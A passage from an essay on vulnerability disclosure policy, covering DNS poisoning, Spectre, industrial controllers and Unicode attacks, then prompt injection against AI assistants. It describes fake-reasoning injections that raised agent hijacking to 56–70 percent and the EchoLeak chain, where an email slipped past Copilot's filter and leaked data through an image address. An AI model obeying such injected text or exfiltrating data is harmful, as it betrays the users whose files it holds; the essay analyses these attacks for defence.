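Kaminsky kept the method secret after the updates came out and planned to explain it at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July, 13 days after the updates were released, the security researcher Thomas Dullien published a guess that was close to the truth. The security firm Matasano, which knew the details, confirmed them in a blog post that it quickly took down. Working attack code was public within days. Updates were already available by then, although many operators had not installed them.

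Random ports are a mitigation because they make a forgery harder to guess but give the resolver no way to recognise one. In August 2008, Evgeniy Polyakov poisoned an updated resolver in about ten hours, using two computers with a very fast connection to it. In 2020, researchers showed that an attacker could sometimes discover the port before guessing the query number. The attack then takes at most about 130,000 guesses (64,500 for the port and 65,500 for the query number) instead of 4.2 billion. Other software makers had to release further mitigations, but the 2008 measure had made ordinary attacks impractical for most of the time between 2008 and 2020.

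### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time its own memory accesses to detect those traces and infer what data the discarded work used, which may include passwords or keys. The Meltdown attack used this to read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. The Spectre attack made other programs leak their secrets and affected nearly every modern processor. The processors were working as designed, and they would have been far slower without speculation.

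Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to embargo publication until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report.

Nobody could redesign processors that customers had already bought, so companies that hadn't designed them did much of the work. Microsoft, Apple and the developers of Linux separated the operating system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs, which stopped Meltdown but slowed some tasks. Google devised a way to build programs that steers the processor away from one of the guesses Spectre relies on. In March 2018, Intel announced that redesigned processors with protection against Meltdown and one variant of Spectre would arrive later that year. The other main variant still needed software measures, and researchers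 kept finding related attacks for years.

The embargo ended early. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large, unexplained change. The Register, a technology news site, worked out the main points and published them on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day. Even after seven months, some of the mitigations weren't ready. Intel's processor updates made some computers restart without warning, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing them.

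Some people also complained about who had received notice. Large cloud companies had months to protect their servers, while many smaller competitors learned about the flaws from the news. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system received no advance notice, and FreeBSD's developers received it only in late December. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned the US government's response team, US-CERT, before the news broke.

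CERT/CC was also left out of the advance notice, and its early advice suffered as a result. In its first public note on the flaws, it said the solution was to replace the processor, although no processor without the flaws existed yet. It soon changed this advice to installing updates. CERT/CC had correctly identified a design flaw in the hardware, but nobody had told it about the updates software makers had spent half a year preparing.

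### OT:ICEFALL and what CVE identifiers changed

Ten years after Project Basecamp, many industrial controllers still accepted commands from anyone who could reach them. In June 2022, the security firm Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a collection of 56 flaws in operational technology (OT), the computers that run industrial equipment. Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022) reports that the flaws affected products from nine manufacturers, including Emerson, Honeywell, Motorola and Siemens. About 38 percent let an attacker obtain login credentials, 21 percent allowed changes to the device's built-in software and 14 percent let an attacker run code. Nine of the flaws came from protocols with no authentication.

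Just under three-quarters of the affected product families had some kind of security certification, so a buyer who relied on the certificate had little reason to suspect that a controller accepted commands from strangers. Forescout's researchers complained that some manufacturers did not give such flaws CVE identifiers, which would at least have let owners know about the flaws and limit the damage. With an identifier, an owner's scanner could find the flaw, and the owner had something specific to raise with the manufacturer. The identifiers did not change the controllers themselves. Forescout urged manufacturers to issue patches but expected this to take a very long time.

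Ron Fabela, co-founder of the industrial security firm SynSaber, thought the identifiers would do more harm than good. He argued that everyone in the industry already knew these protocols lacked authentication, and that the same fact could lead to thousands of identifiers across different products. Security teams would then have to track many entries that had no patch and few mitigations.

Fabela's objection is strongest for the nine flaws in protocols that were never meant to authenticate anyone. Owners learn very little from the same entry repeated for each product that uses such a protocol, and the current CVE rules would allow a single shared identifier if the protocol can't be used securely. But Forescout also found many devices with poor user authentication. A manufacturer can repair a broken password check, and an owner can't tell from general knowledge of the industry which devices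 have that flaw.

ICEFALL is better evidence for identifiers than for embargoes. Forescout worked with CISA, which published advisories on several of the products when the report came out. Forescout advised owners to find the vulnerable devices, separate them from other networks, watch their traffic and use the physical switches that block remote changes. Owners could have done most of this at any time in the previous decade, but they needed the published list to know which devices to start with.

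### Trojan Source and Bad Characters

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and their colleagues reported two related weaknesses to two groups of companies. Both came from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Unicode includes invisible control characters so that it can handle Arabic and Hebrew, which run from right to left, alongside English. These characters change the order in which text appears on screen but not the order in which a computer stores it.

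In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson used invisible characters that change the order in which text is displayed. These characters can make program code appear in a different order to a person than to a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. In one example, a reviewer sees a function that subtracts money from a bank account. The word "return" appears to be part of a comment, which the computer ignores. In the stored order, it falls just outside the comment, so the function stops before it subtracts anything, and an account that should drop from 100 to 50 stays at 100. Both the compiler and the program that displays the code are working correctly.

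The Bad Characters attacks used similar tricks against language software such as translation systems and filters for abusive comments. Someone could insert invisible characters into a sentence, or replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. A person would see no difference, but the model would receive different input and could give a wrong answer. All eight models the researchers tested were vulnerable to at least some of these attacks.

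The researchers treated the two reports as a natural experiment, and *Talking Trojan* (2022) analyses the Trojan Source disclosure. They sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and published on 1 November, after a 99-day embargo. All nineteen development-tool suppliers they contacted confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Eleven had bounty programmes, five of which paid a total of $11,232.

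Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, gives a fuller account of what changed:

| Type of product | Made a change | Declined or made no commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code repositories | GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab | None listed |
| Code editors | Visual Studio Code and Emacs; Visual Studio and Sublime Text in part | None listed |
| Languages and compilers | Rust, GCC and Julia; LLVM in a separate checking tool | Java and Node.js declined; Go and C# made no commitment; Python might act later |

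Either the editor or the language could block the attack, so the developers of each could blame the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because the attack deceives human reviewers and the Java team doesn't make review tools. The Node.js developers objected that their software checks code only when it runs, so a false alarm could stop a working program. GitHub had no control over any language's rules but could put a warning above suspicious code.

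The languages hardly changed. Boucher and Anderson wrote that all of them were still formally vulnerable because their specifications were the same as before. The people who protected users had mostly done so by changing related software rather than the flawed design itself, much as operating system makers did for Meltdown.

Getting anyone to act took a lot of work. Boucher found that the outside companies that sort reports for vendors replied quickly but often dismissed the flaw because it didn't resemble anything they knew. Asking for the vendor's own staff to review the report usually got a better answer. Boucher also noticed that vendors gave the flaws more attention once they had CVE identifiers. Several recipients could have issued these themselves, but none did, so the researchers went to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. MITRE issued them against the Unicode specification.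 The coordinator CERT/CC gave the vendors a shared message board. But companies typically don't pay bounties for reports that arrive through CERT/CC, which gives researchers who want to be paid a reason to leave it out at first.

The embargo had small leaks. Boucher and Anderson had GitHub search more than a billion code changes made in 2021 for signs of the attack. The search found no clear case of malicious use, but it showed that two recipients of the confidential report had been trying out the technique in public before the embargo ended.

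### What the comparison shows about AI companies

The response to Bad Characters was much weaker. The researchers had told four suppliers of large language systems about the flaw. By the time they gave a talk on the two cases in 2022, only Google had acted, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Microsoft was still working on a fix.

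At least two defenses were available, and neither required retraining a model. A supplier could strip invisible characters out of the text before the model received it. The researchers also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition software, so that the model got only what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions and most of those that used lookalike letters, but it lowered translation scores by 6.2 percent even on ordinary text.

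Light Blue Touchpaper suggests three possible reasons for the difference: data scientists may have a different attitude to security from people who write compilers, large models are slow and expensive to rebuild and test, and the press paid little attention to attacks on machine learning. The two reports also differed in more than their recipients. Trojan Source threatened to put hidden backdoors in important software, which is more alarming than a mistranslated sentence. It also had CVE identifiers and a coordinator, and some of its mitigations only had to display a warning.

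The numbers are small as well. Nine of nineteen toolmakers committed to a patch, and one of four language suppliers had acted. If all 23 had been equally likely to respond, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that the four language suppliers included no more than one of the ten that responded. Once Microsoft is included, the rates are about the same, and only the difference in speed remains. The comparison therefore suggests that AI companies may respond slowly, but it can't establish that they are less willing to act than other software companies.

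It is also hard to know how much of the response to Trojan Source was due to the advance notice. The makers of the programming language Julia got no private report, yet they blocked the attack after it became public. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study with a comparison group, found 475 security problems at 129 organisations. The researchers sent private reports on 40 of them in March 2026. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems were gone, both at organisations that had received a report and at those that had not. The problems were exposed databases and badly configured email, which the owners could have fixed themselves. Each report was only a single email, whereas Boucher and his colleagues had followed up for months and had a publication date to point to. A private report without follow-up or a publication date may achieve nothing, even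 for a flaw that is easy to fix.

### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

The makers of DNS software had a measure ready that made an attack tens of thousands of times harder. Whether advance notice of a prompt injection can achieve anything similar depends on what model developers can change.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends designing around the weakness. It prioritizes limiting what the system can do, through safeguards that don't depend on a language model, over keeping malicious text away from the model.

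*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. A chat system labels each piece of text with a role, such as the user's request, a web page fetched by a tool, or the model's own reasoning. The model should obey the user and treat the web page only as information. The researchers found that models largely ignore the labels and infer the role from how the text sounds.

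To measure this, the researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of the role labels. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the wording was identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, it gave text from the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent when they removed all the labels and 85 percent when they labelled the whole conversation as coming from the user, so the false label made no difference.

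The same thing happened with text that sounds like a user's request. On four models, the probes gave such text a 76 to 88 percent probability of coming from the user, even when it was labeled as tool output. An instruction hidden in an email can likewise sound like a user's request even though it reaches the model as tool output.

Ye and colleagues then used this finding to build an attack, adding fake reasoning in the model's own style to a harmful request or a web page. In the web page test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a page containing an instruction to upload the file. The ordinary version of the attack worked 26 percent of the time on one model and at most 2 percent of the time on the others. With fake reasoning added, it worked 56 to 70 percent of the time. In tests with harmful requests, absurd reasoning, such as the claim that drug instructions were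 fine because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as well as a plausible argument. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the model's style, the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

The probes could also predict which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the researchers varied the text around a fixed command, for instance by claiming that the command came from the user. The command worked 2 percent of the time when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a real user, and 70 percent of the time when the resemblance was greatest.

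If this account is right, a vendor that trains its model on reported attacks mostly teaches it to recognise those attacks. The vendor could instead train the model to discount anything that sounds like reasoning, but the model would then have to discount its own reasoning too. The account supports Bargury's complaint that blocking one prompt doesn't fix prompt injection, and it explains how a model can do very well on a benchmark of familiar attacks and then fail against a new style.

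It is less certain how far the result extends. The researchers probed only four models, none of them among the largest, and the paper's attacks were on OpenAI models that are now more than a year old. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, which excerpts an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cui and Ye have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist benchmark attacks far better. They may have learned to tell who is speaking or memorised more attacks. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two, but a vendor could do so by using probes on its own model.

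In the same article, Ye sees "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. The paper leaves more room for a solution. It presents as an open question how model design and training could separate roles cleanly, and suggests that a system might detect an attack by comparing a text's label with the role the model perceives. Neither is a fix that a vendor could release at the end of a 90-day embargo.

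Prompt injection also differs from DNS poisoning in how much protection a mitigation provides. An attacker who has to guess a random port can't improve the odds through skill, at least until someone finds a way to learn the port without guessing. A prompt attacker, however, can study failed attempts and rewrite the text. A 0.2 percent success rate on a benchmark therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and nobody can calculate from it how long a determined attacker would need.

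### Designs that limit what injected text can do

The NCSC's post cites a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing this harm by design. The paper's system, CaMeL, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of information, and checks every action against a set of rules.

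Suppose the user of an email assistant asks for a summary of her inbox. The planning model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the reading model summarise them and shows her the result. A hidden instruction in a message may fool the reading model, but the program contains no step that sends mail, and the reading model can't add one. If the user asks the assistant to forward a document to an address found in an email, the software has a record that the address came from a stranger and can block the action or ask her first.

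This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. In the researchers' tests on a standard set of agent tasks, the protected system completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one. It handles requests such as "do whatever this email asks" poorly, because the plan can't be written before the email is read. The design limits the harm from fooling the model but doesn't make the model harder to fool, so an injected instruction can still make a summary false or misleading.

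The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, recommends simpler limits on permissions (CIS, 2026), which organisations that use AI products can apply without advance notice of any particular attack. Notice becomes useful when a researcher has found a way around the limits that a vendor thought it had already set.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. They had found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, send out confidential information without the victim clicking on anything.

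The attacker sent an email with instructions that seemed meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions were to leak the most sensitive information Copilot could find through the address of an image, as in Bargury's attack on ChatGPT. Microsoft allowed images only from certain addresses, but the researchers found a permitted Microsoft service that would forward the request to their own server.

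Only one part of this chain depends on the model's inability to separate instructions from data. Microsoft could recognise more kinds of malicious email, remove links and images from Copilot's answers, or stop its own service from passing requests on. A vendor can make product changes like these in weeks or months. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the details became public in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The company said no customers had been affected.

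Microsoft had closed only one route by which a hijacked assistant could leak data, and the underlying model could still follow instructions in an email. But the fix did protect companies from having documents stolen by that route, and the private report gave Microsoft time to make it before anyone else learned the method.

### Which design flaws gained from notice

Advance notice achieved the most when a few organisations could add protection around a flawed design without waiting for its replacement. A handful of DNS vendors supplied most of the world's resolvers, and a few companies made the operating systems that could block Meltdown. Microsoft alone could change Copilot. A private report to the manufacturer could do much less when protection depended on thousands of equipment owners rearranging their networks, as with ICEFALL.

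Notice also helped only when the recipient saw the protection as its own job. Oracle had the same notice as the Rust developers and could have made Java's compiler warn about hidden control characters, as they did with Rust's, but it chose not to. Whether a design flaw is inherent is therefore a poor guide to whether notice will help. Notice was very useful for DNS, even though resolvers still can't recognise a forged reply unless someone has signed the real one. Most suppliers of language systems did nothing for months, although they could have filtered out invisible characters.

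Advance notice can be useful even when a flaw is already known. DNS specialists knew that the query number was too short and that random ports would help, but not that an attacker could keep trying without a pause. That discovery made a tolerable weakness urgent, and vendors needed time to respond before attackers learned of it. Similarly, Microsoft knew about prompt injection but not about the way EchoLeak got past its protections.

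A researcher who reports that an AI model confuses instructions with data tells the vendor nothing new. If she has found a new style of attack, like the fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues used, the vendor can train its model to resist that style, and the benefit lasts until somebody finds another. If she has found a new route for sending data out, as with EchoLeak, closing it also stops future attacks that would use the same route.

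## Whether delay protects anyone when no fix is coming

Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used, so the embargo protected its customers. When a vendor has no fix to release or declines to change anything, it is less clear whom silence protects. That depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw and whether users could act on a warning.

### Disclosure as an order of six events

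Householder and Spring (2022), in *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)*, describe every disclosure as a sequence of events. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines six of them:

- V: the vendor learns of the flaw.
- F: the vendor has a fix ready.
- D: the fix is in place on the affected systems.
- P: the public learns of the flaw.
- X: someone publishes a method of attack in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
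- A: someone observes a real attack that uses the flaw.

Six events can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, and CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists the 70 that satisfy its model's constraints. A vendor has to know about a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix has to exist before anyone can install it. The model also assumes that the vendor hears of the flaw before the public does or immediately afterwards, and that publishing an attack informs the public at once.

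Each sequence scores from 0 to 12, with one point for each pair of events in the preferred order. The best is V, F, D, P, X, A, in which the fix is in place before the public learns of the vulnerability. The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, in which attacks come first and the fix comes last.

If no fix exists, F (fix ready) and D (fix in place) never happen. The other four events can occur in 12 orders under the same rules, and only six of the twelve preferences still apply. The lost ones include the two preferences for having a fix ready and having it in place before the public learns of the flaw, which were the reason to delay publication while the vendor worked. The preference for telling the vendor before the public remains, but an email the day before publication satisfies it. The public should also still learn of the flaw before anyone publishes an attack method and before attacks begin,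 which favours publishing early.

Without a fix, the model gives little support to an embargo. But it only ranks the orders in which events can happen, so a gap of one day counts the same as a gap of a year. It also assumes no causal link between a published exploit and later attacks, though that link is what worries critics of immediate publication. And it leaves out users who protect themselves without a fix, such as by disconnecting an AI assistant from their mailbox. A comparison of delay and publication has to include the amount of harm as well as the order of events.

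### An illustrative comparison of harm

Suppose a flaw harms h0 people a day while it is secret, h1 people a day just after publication, and h2 people a day once users have protected themselves. The researcher can publish at once or wait T days. The comparison covers a fixed period of N days, long enough for users to respond in either case.

In the first case, the vendor does nothing during the delay, and users need a days after publication to protect themselves. The total harm is

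- h1 × a + h2 × (N − a) if she publishes at once, and
- h0 × T + h1 × a + h2 × (N − T − a) if she waits.

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the effect of waiting, (h0 − h2) × T. The surge of attacks after publication cancels out because it happens whether she publishes now or later. Waiting replaces T days when users are protected with T days when only people who found the flaw themselves know about it.

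In the second case, the vendor will have a mitigation ready on day T whether or not the flaw is public, and users can do nothing before then. If she publishes at once, users are harmed at the higher rate h1 for T days. If she waits until the mitigation is ready, they are harmed at the rate h0 for those days. Waiting therefore changes the total harm by (h0 − h1) × T. The DNS flaw of 2008 was close to this case, since most users depended on updates that vendors were still writing.

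The table uses invented numbers, with h1 = 10, h2 = 4 and a delay of 60 days. The two flaws differ only in how much harm they do while they are secret.

| | Widely known class of flaw (h0 = 9) | Obscure flaw (h0 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor does nothing | 300 more victims | 180 fewer victims |
| Vendor has a mitigation on day 60 | 60 fewer victims | 540 fewer victims |

Waiting to publish the widely known flaw does considerable harm if the vendor is idle and only a little good if the vendor is working on a fix. Waiting helps in both cases when the flaw is obscure, because publication gives attackers information they lacked and users can't protect themselves well enough to make up for it.

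While the researcher stays silent, h0 may not stay at 1, because someone else may find the flaw and use it quietly against people who have had no warning. The top right-hand figure is calculated with h0 fixed at 1. Taken literally, it implies that the researcher should never publish an obscure flaw that the vendor ignores, since every further day of silence saves three more people.

Suppose instead that the flaw harms nobody until attackers find it, then harms eight people a day. Another day of silence is then worthwhile only while the chance that attackers have already found it is below h2/8, or 50 percent. If they have a 1 percent chance of finding it each day, the chance that they have already found it reaches 50 percent after 69 days. If the daily chance is 10 percent, that takes seven days.

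The comparison leaves out several factors. Publicity may push an idle vendor to act, which would favor early publication. Users who protect themselves by disconnecting an assistant also lose its help. The people harmed during a delay may not be the same people harmed after publication, and adding them together hides that. A researcher can also publish a warning but withhold the method, which might bring harm close to h2 without first raising it all the way to h1.

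### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery is the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else has already found. In 2026, several open-source maintainers concluded that AI had made rediscovery so likely that embargoes no longer worked.

Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, raised the question in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in such software. His projects were getting a seemingly endless stream of reports from researchers who used language models to search for flaws. Stanley worried that the companies running these models would train them on the researchers' prompts, making the same flaws easier for other users to find. He was tempted to assume that any flaw found this way was "trivially discoverable by others" and to give up on embargoes for such flaws.

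Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought the training risk was minor because lists like the one hosting the discussion allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than a large model takes to train. Bachmeyer (2026), replying in the same thread, saw a simpler danger. If a model can find a bug for an honest researcher, it can find it for a criminal too, so maintainers should treat such bugs as already public. Tarreau (2026), the creator of HAProxy and a longtime Linux maintainer, was increasingly doing so. He fixes the bug and releases the new version without waiting, but still leaves unneeded details out of the public notes on the change.

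In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that security bugs found by AI are public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this would help the team that receives private reports. The Linux kernel's *security bugs* policy now requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously (quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Torvalds also complained that people who report to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers waste time on duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports*.

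A developer in the *Documentation* discussion said that the kernel's security team had received about one duplicate report a day in the previous week, and that some bugs had been reported three times. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug in the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that someone else had recently published.

This is good evidence that rediscovery happens quickly, but it doesn't give a value for h0. One duplicate a day would be a large share of five reports but a small share of a hundred. The duplicates also leave out discoveries by attackers with the same tools, who don't report what they find, so those discoveries can only be inferred.

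Dahlman doubted that all AI discoveries were equally easy to repeat. A bug that a small model finds on a home computer is much closer to being public than one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Tarreau answered that a determined person could run a small model several times and find the same bug more slowly. Their disagreement suggests that it is useful to consider how much effort a discovery took when deciding on a delay.

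Dahlman also pointed out that ending an embargo doesn't produce a fix. AI has made it easier to report flaws, but not equally easy to repair them, and sudden publication forces developers to drop other work. According to ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), the maintainers of BIND, the DNS program, were handling reports at more than ten times the historic rate, some of them from their own AI searches.

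A company called ROI AI similarly argued on the list that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones help attackers. Bachmeyer replied that keeping a flaw secret takes effort and can delay the patch. If an attacker finds the same flaw, users suffer attacks while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine, but answered for the sake of the human readers. In October, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

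Nearly all of this concerns bugs that maintainers can fix. They drop the embargo partly because it slows down the repair, a reason that doesn't apply to a flaw with no fix. If publication would tell attackers nothing new, h0 equals h1, and waiting for a mitigation neither helps nor hurts. Rediscovery makes delay harmful only if a warning would let users protect themselves or publicity would make the vendor move faster.

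The evidence also comes from software whose source code anyone can give to a model. Someone looking for a new way to steal data through a hosted assistant has to experiment on the live product, where the vendor may notice. A multi-step attack like EchoLeak may therefore stay secret longer than a kernel bug, although prompt injection in general is already publicly known.

### Why publication may help attackers more

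Bargury argues that researchers gain nothing by keeping quiet about a flaw nobody can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, start from a similar premise but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If nobody can fix a weakness, defenders gain little from hearing about it, while attackers gain as much as ever.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research that people might misuse. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who released similar models borrowed their arguments from software security: attackers would build their own anyway, and defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments worked for software because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely,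 and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Other fields lack those advantages. In 2003, the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The locks were working as designed. Blaze wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective except replacing the master-key system with one that had no master key. Owners would have had to do that by hand, building by building. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility for publishing the method.

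Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more by asking what each side would have known without it and what each can do with the information. How much it helps defenders depends largely on whether the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" and on whether one organisation can impose a solution or many people have to act separately. A design flaw in a hosted AI assistant is part of the system's fundamentals, but the company that runs the assistant can impose any solution for all its users.

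Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves. In the illustrative comparison, this group accounts for the difference between h0 and h1. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers.

AI probably changes who belongs to this middle group in two ways. Some attackers who once relied on published flaws can now find flaws on their own, so they gain less from publication. Others who couldn't previously have turned a written description into an attack can now ask a model to do it. The kernel developers have evidence for the first change, but the second would make publication more dangerous and wouldn't show up in a count of duplicate reports.

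Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers have a legitimate reason to publish a flaw that attackers are likely to find independently, but if only other careful researchers are likely to find it, they could all keep it quiet.

The two conclusions conflict less when we consider what users can do. A landlord who reads about master keys would have to pay a lot to protect the building, while the owner of an email assistant can withdraw its permission to send mail in a few minutes. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is therefore weaker for an AI product with a setting users can switch off, and stronger for a jailbreak that works on every chatbot, because the public can't act on a warning about it. They call their conclusion tentative,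 and they set aside benefits of openness unrelated to security.

Their argument also applies to whether to release working code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a guide for researchers who attack language models, recommends releasing it where appropriate, because attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack and busy defenders may not. Skilled attackers will rebuild it, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code makes the most difference to less skilled people, and that includes attackers as well as defenders. When a flaw has no fix, defenders can still use the code to test their own settings, though many only need to know which setting to change.

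The guide gives more cautious advice about publication. Researchers who can't complete a coordinated disclosure should try to reach other affected parties, then decide whether to publish at all, and explain their reasoning in the paper.

### Whether users have a right to know

So far the argument has been about which choice leads to less harm. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents a hypothetical case where that is the wrong question for some people. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the device, but patients still use it and new patients still receive it. In this scenario, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even after publication, and other researchers would learn nothing from it. The researchers must either tell everyone or tell no one.

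A consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, would keep the flaw secret. The implant gives a patient ten more years of life. If patients heard about the flaw, some would refuse the implant or have it removed, and others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. A deontologist, who judges an action by duties and rights, would publish the flaw because patients have a right to informed consent, even if most of them would rather not know.

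Attacks cause no harm at any stage in this case, so the harm comparison's formulas give zero for any delay. All the harm comes from the protective measures that patients take, which the comparison leaves out. The case also isolates a reason to publish other than preventing attacks.

Kohno, who helped find flaws in a real implant in 2008, and his colleagues don't say which answer is right, and they stress that real cases are more complicated. Researchers might involve the regulator and work with doctors on a warning that causes less alarm. They would also have to guess whether attackers already know about the flaw. If publication would lead to more attacks, a deontologist would have to consider the rights of the people attacked as well.

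The dilemma is milder for most AI products. A needless warning about an email assistant does little harm, because someone who stops using it loses some convenience. The right to know also doesn't require full publication. A patient deciding about an implant needs to know that a stranger could interfere with it and how likely that is, but doesn't need the radio commands. Likewise, users of an assistant can give informed consent if they know that an email might make it leak their files. The right to know therefore supports publishing the risk early much more strongly than it supports publishing a working prompt.

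Kohno and colleagues also consider several versions of a more ordinary disclosure. In the basic version, both ethical frameworks lead to telling the manufacturer first. In another, the manufacturer would never write a patch and would sue to stop publication. Reporting privately would then do users the most harm, since they would get neither a patch nor a warning. A further version makes it very uncertain whether attackers will find the flaw on their own. This is the uncertainty in h0, which neither framework can remove.

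### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to publish about a design flaw on a much larger scale. They announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so programmers cannot patch them. As with MD5, the remedy is to replace the affected algorithms. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

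The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but they brought their own move to the new algorithms forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had publicly warned owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up the same move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's statement that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Delay therefore does harm that the daily rates in the harm comparison don't include, because replacing the algorithm afterwards doesn't protect messages that someone recorded during an embargo.

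It made sense for the companies to withhold the method. Attackers need it, but organisations can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it, so a warning helps them even if it omits the method. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate danger but that researchers expected the attacks to improve. Organisations therefore had reason to start early.

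The NSA's warning left out the details but still gave attackers a clue. On the day it was published, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared its recommendations with the agency's earlier guidance and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Attackers can make the same inference and concentrate their search on those curves. They would still be far from having the attack, but in 2008 outsiders guessed most of the DNS attack method within two weeks of the updates.

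The day before the companies' statement, Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the warning gave defenders too little information. NIST, which sets civilian cryptographic standards, had named no algorithms either, and the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Organisations had to rely on hints from people such as Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed and who advised them to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian feared a rushed replacement that would cost more than a planned one and might take important systems down. The companies' statement confirmed in general terms where the problem lay, but it didn't specify which systems to replace first.

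Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep such a weakness secret. He had no evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information could say. If it did know and kept quiet, the world lost years in which it could have replaced the algorithms calmly. An embargo on any design flaw protects users only if the people who know about the flaw don't want to exploit it. Telling a government first may give the method to a capable attacker.

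Rediscovery also limits how long the silence can last. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months, using some of the most advanced models, though they didn't say whether they had found the same ones. Others could still repeat discoveries that took that much computing, and both companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They also withheld the exact dates, so outsiders can't judge whether the public warning came promptly.

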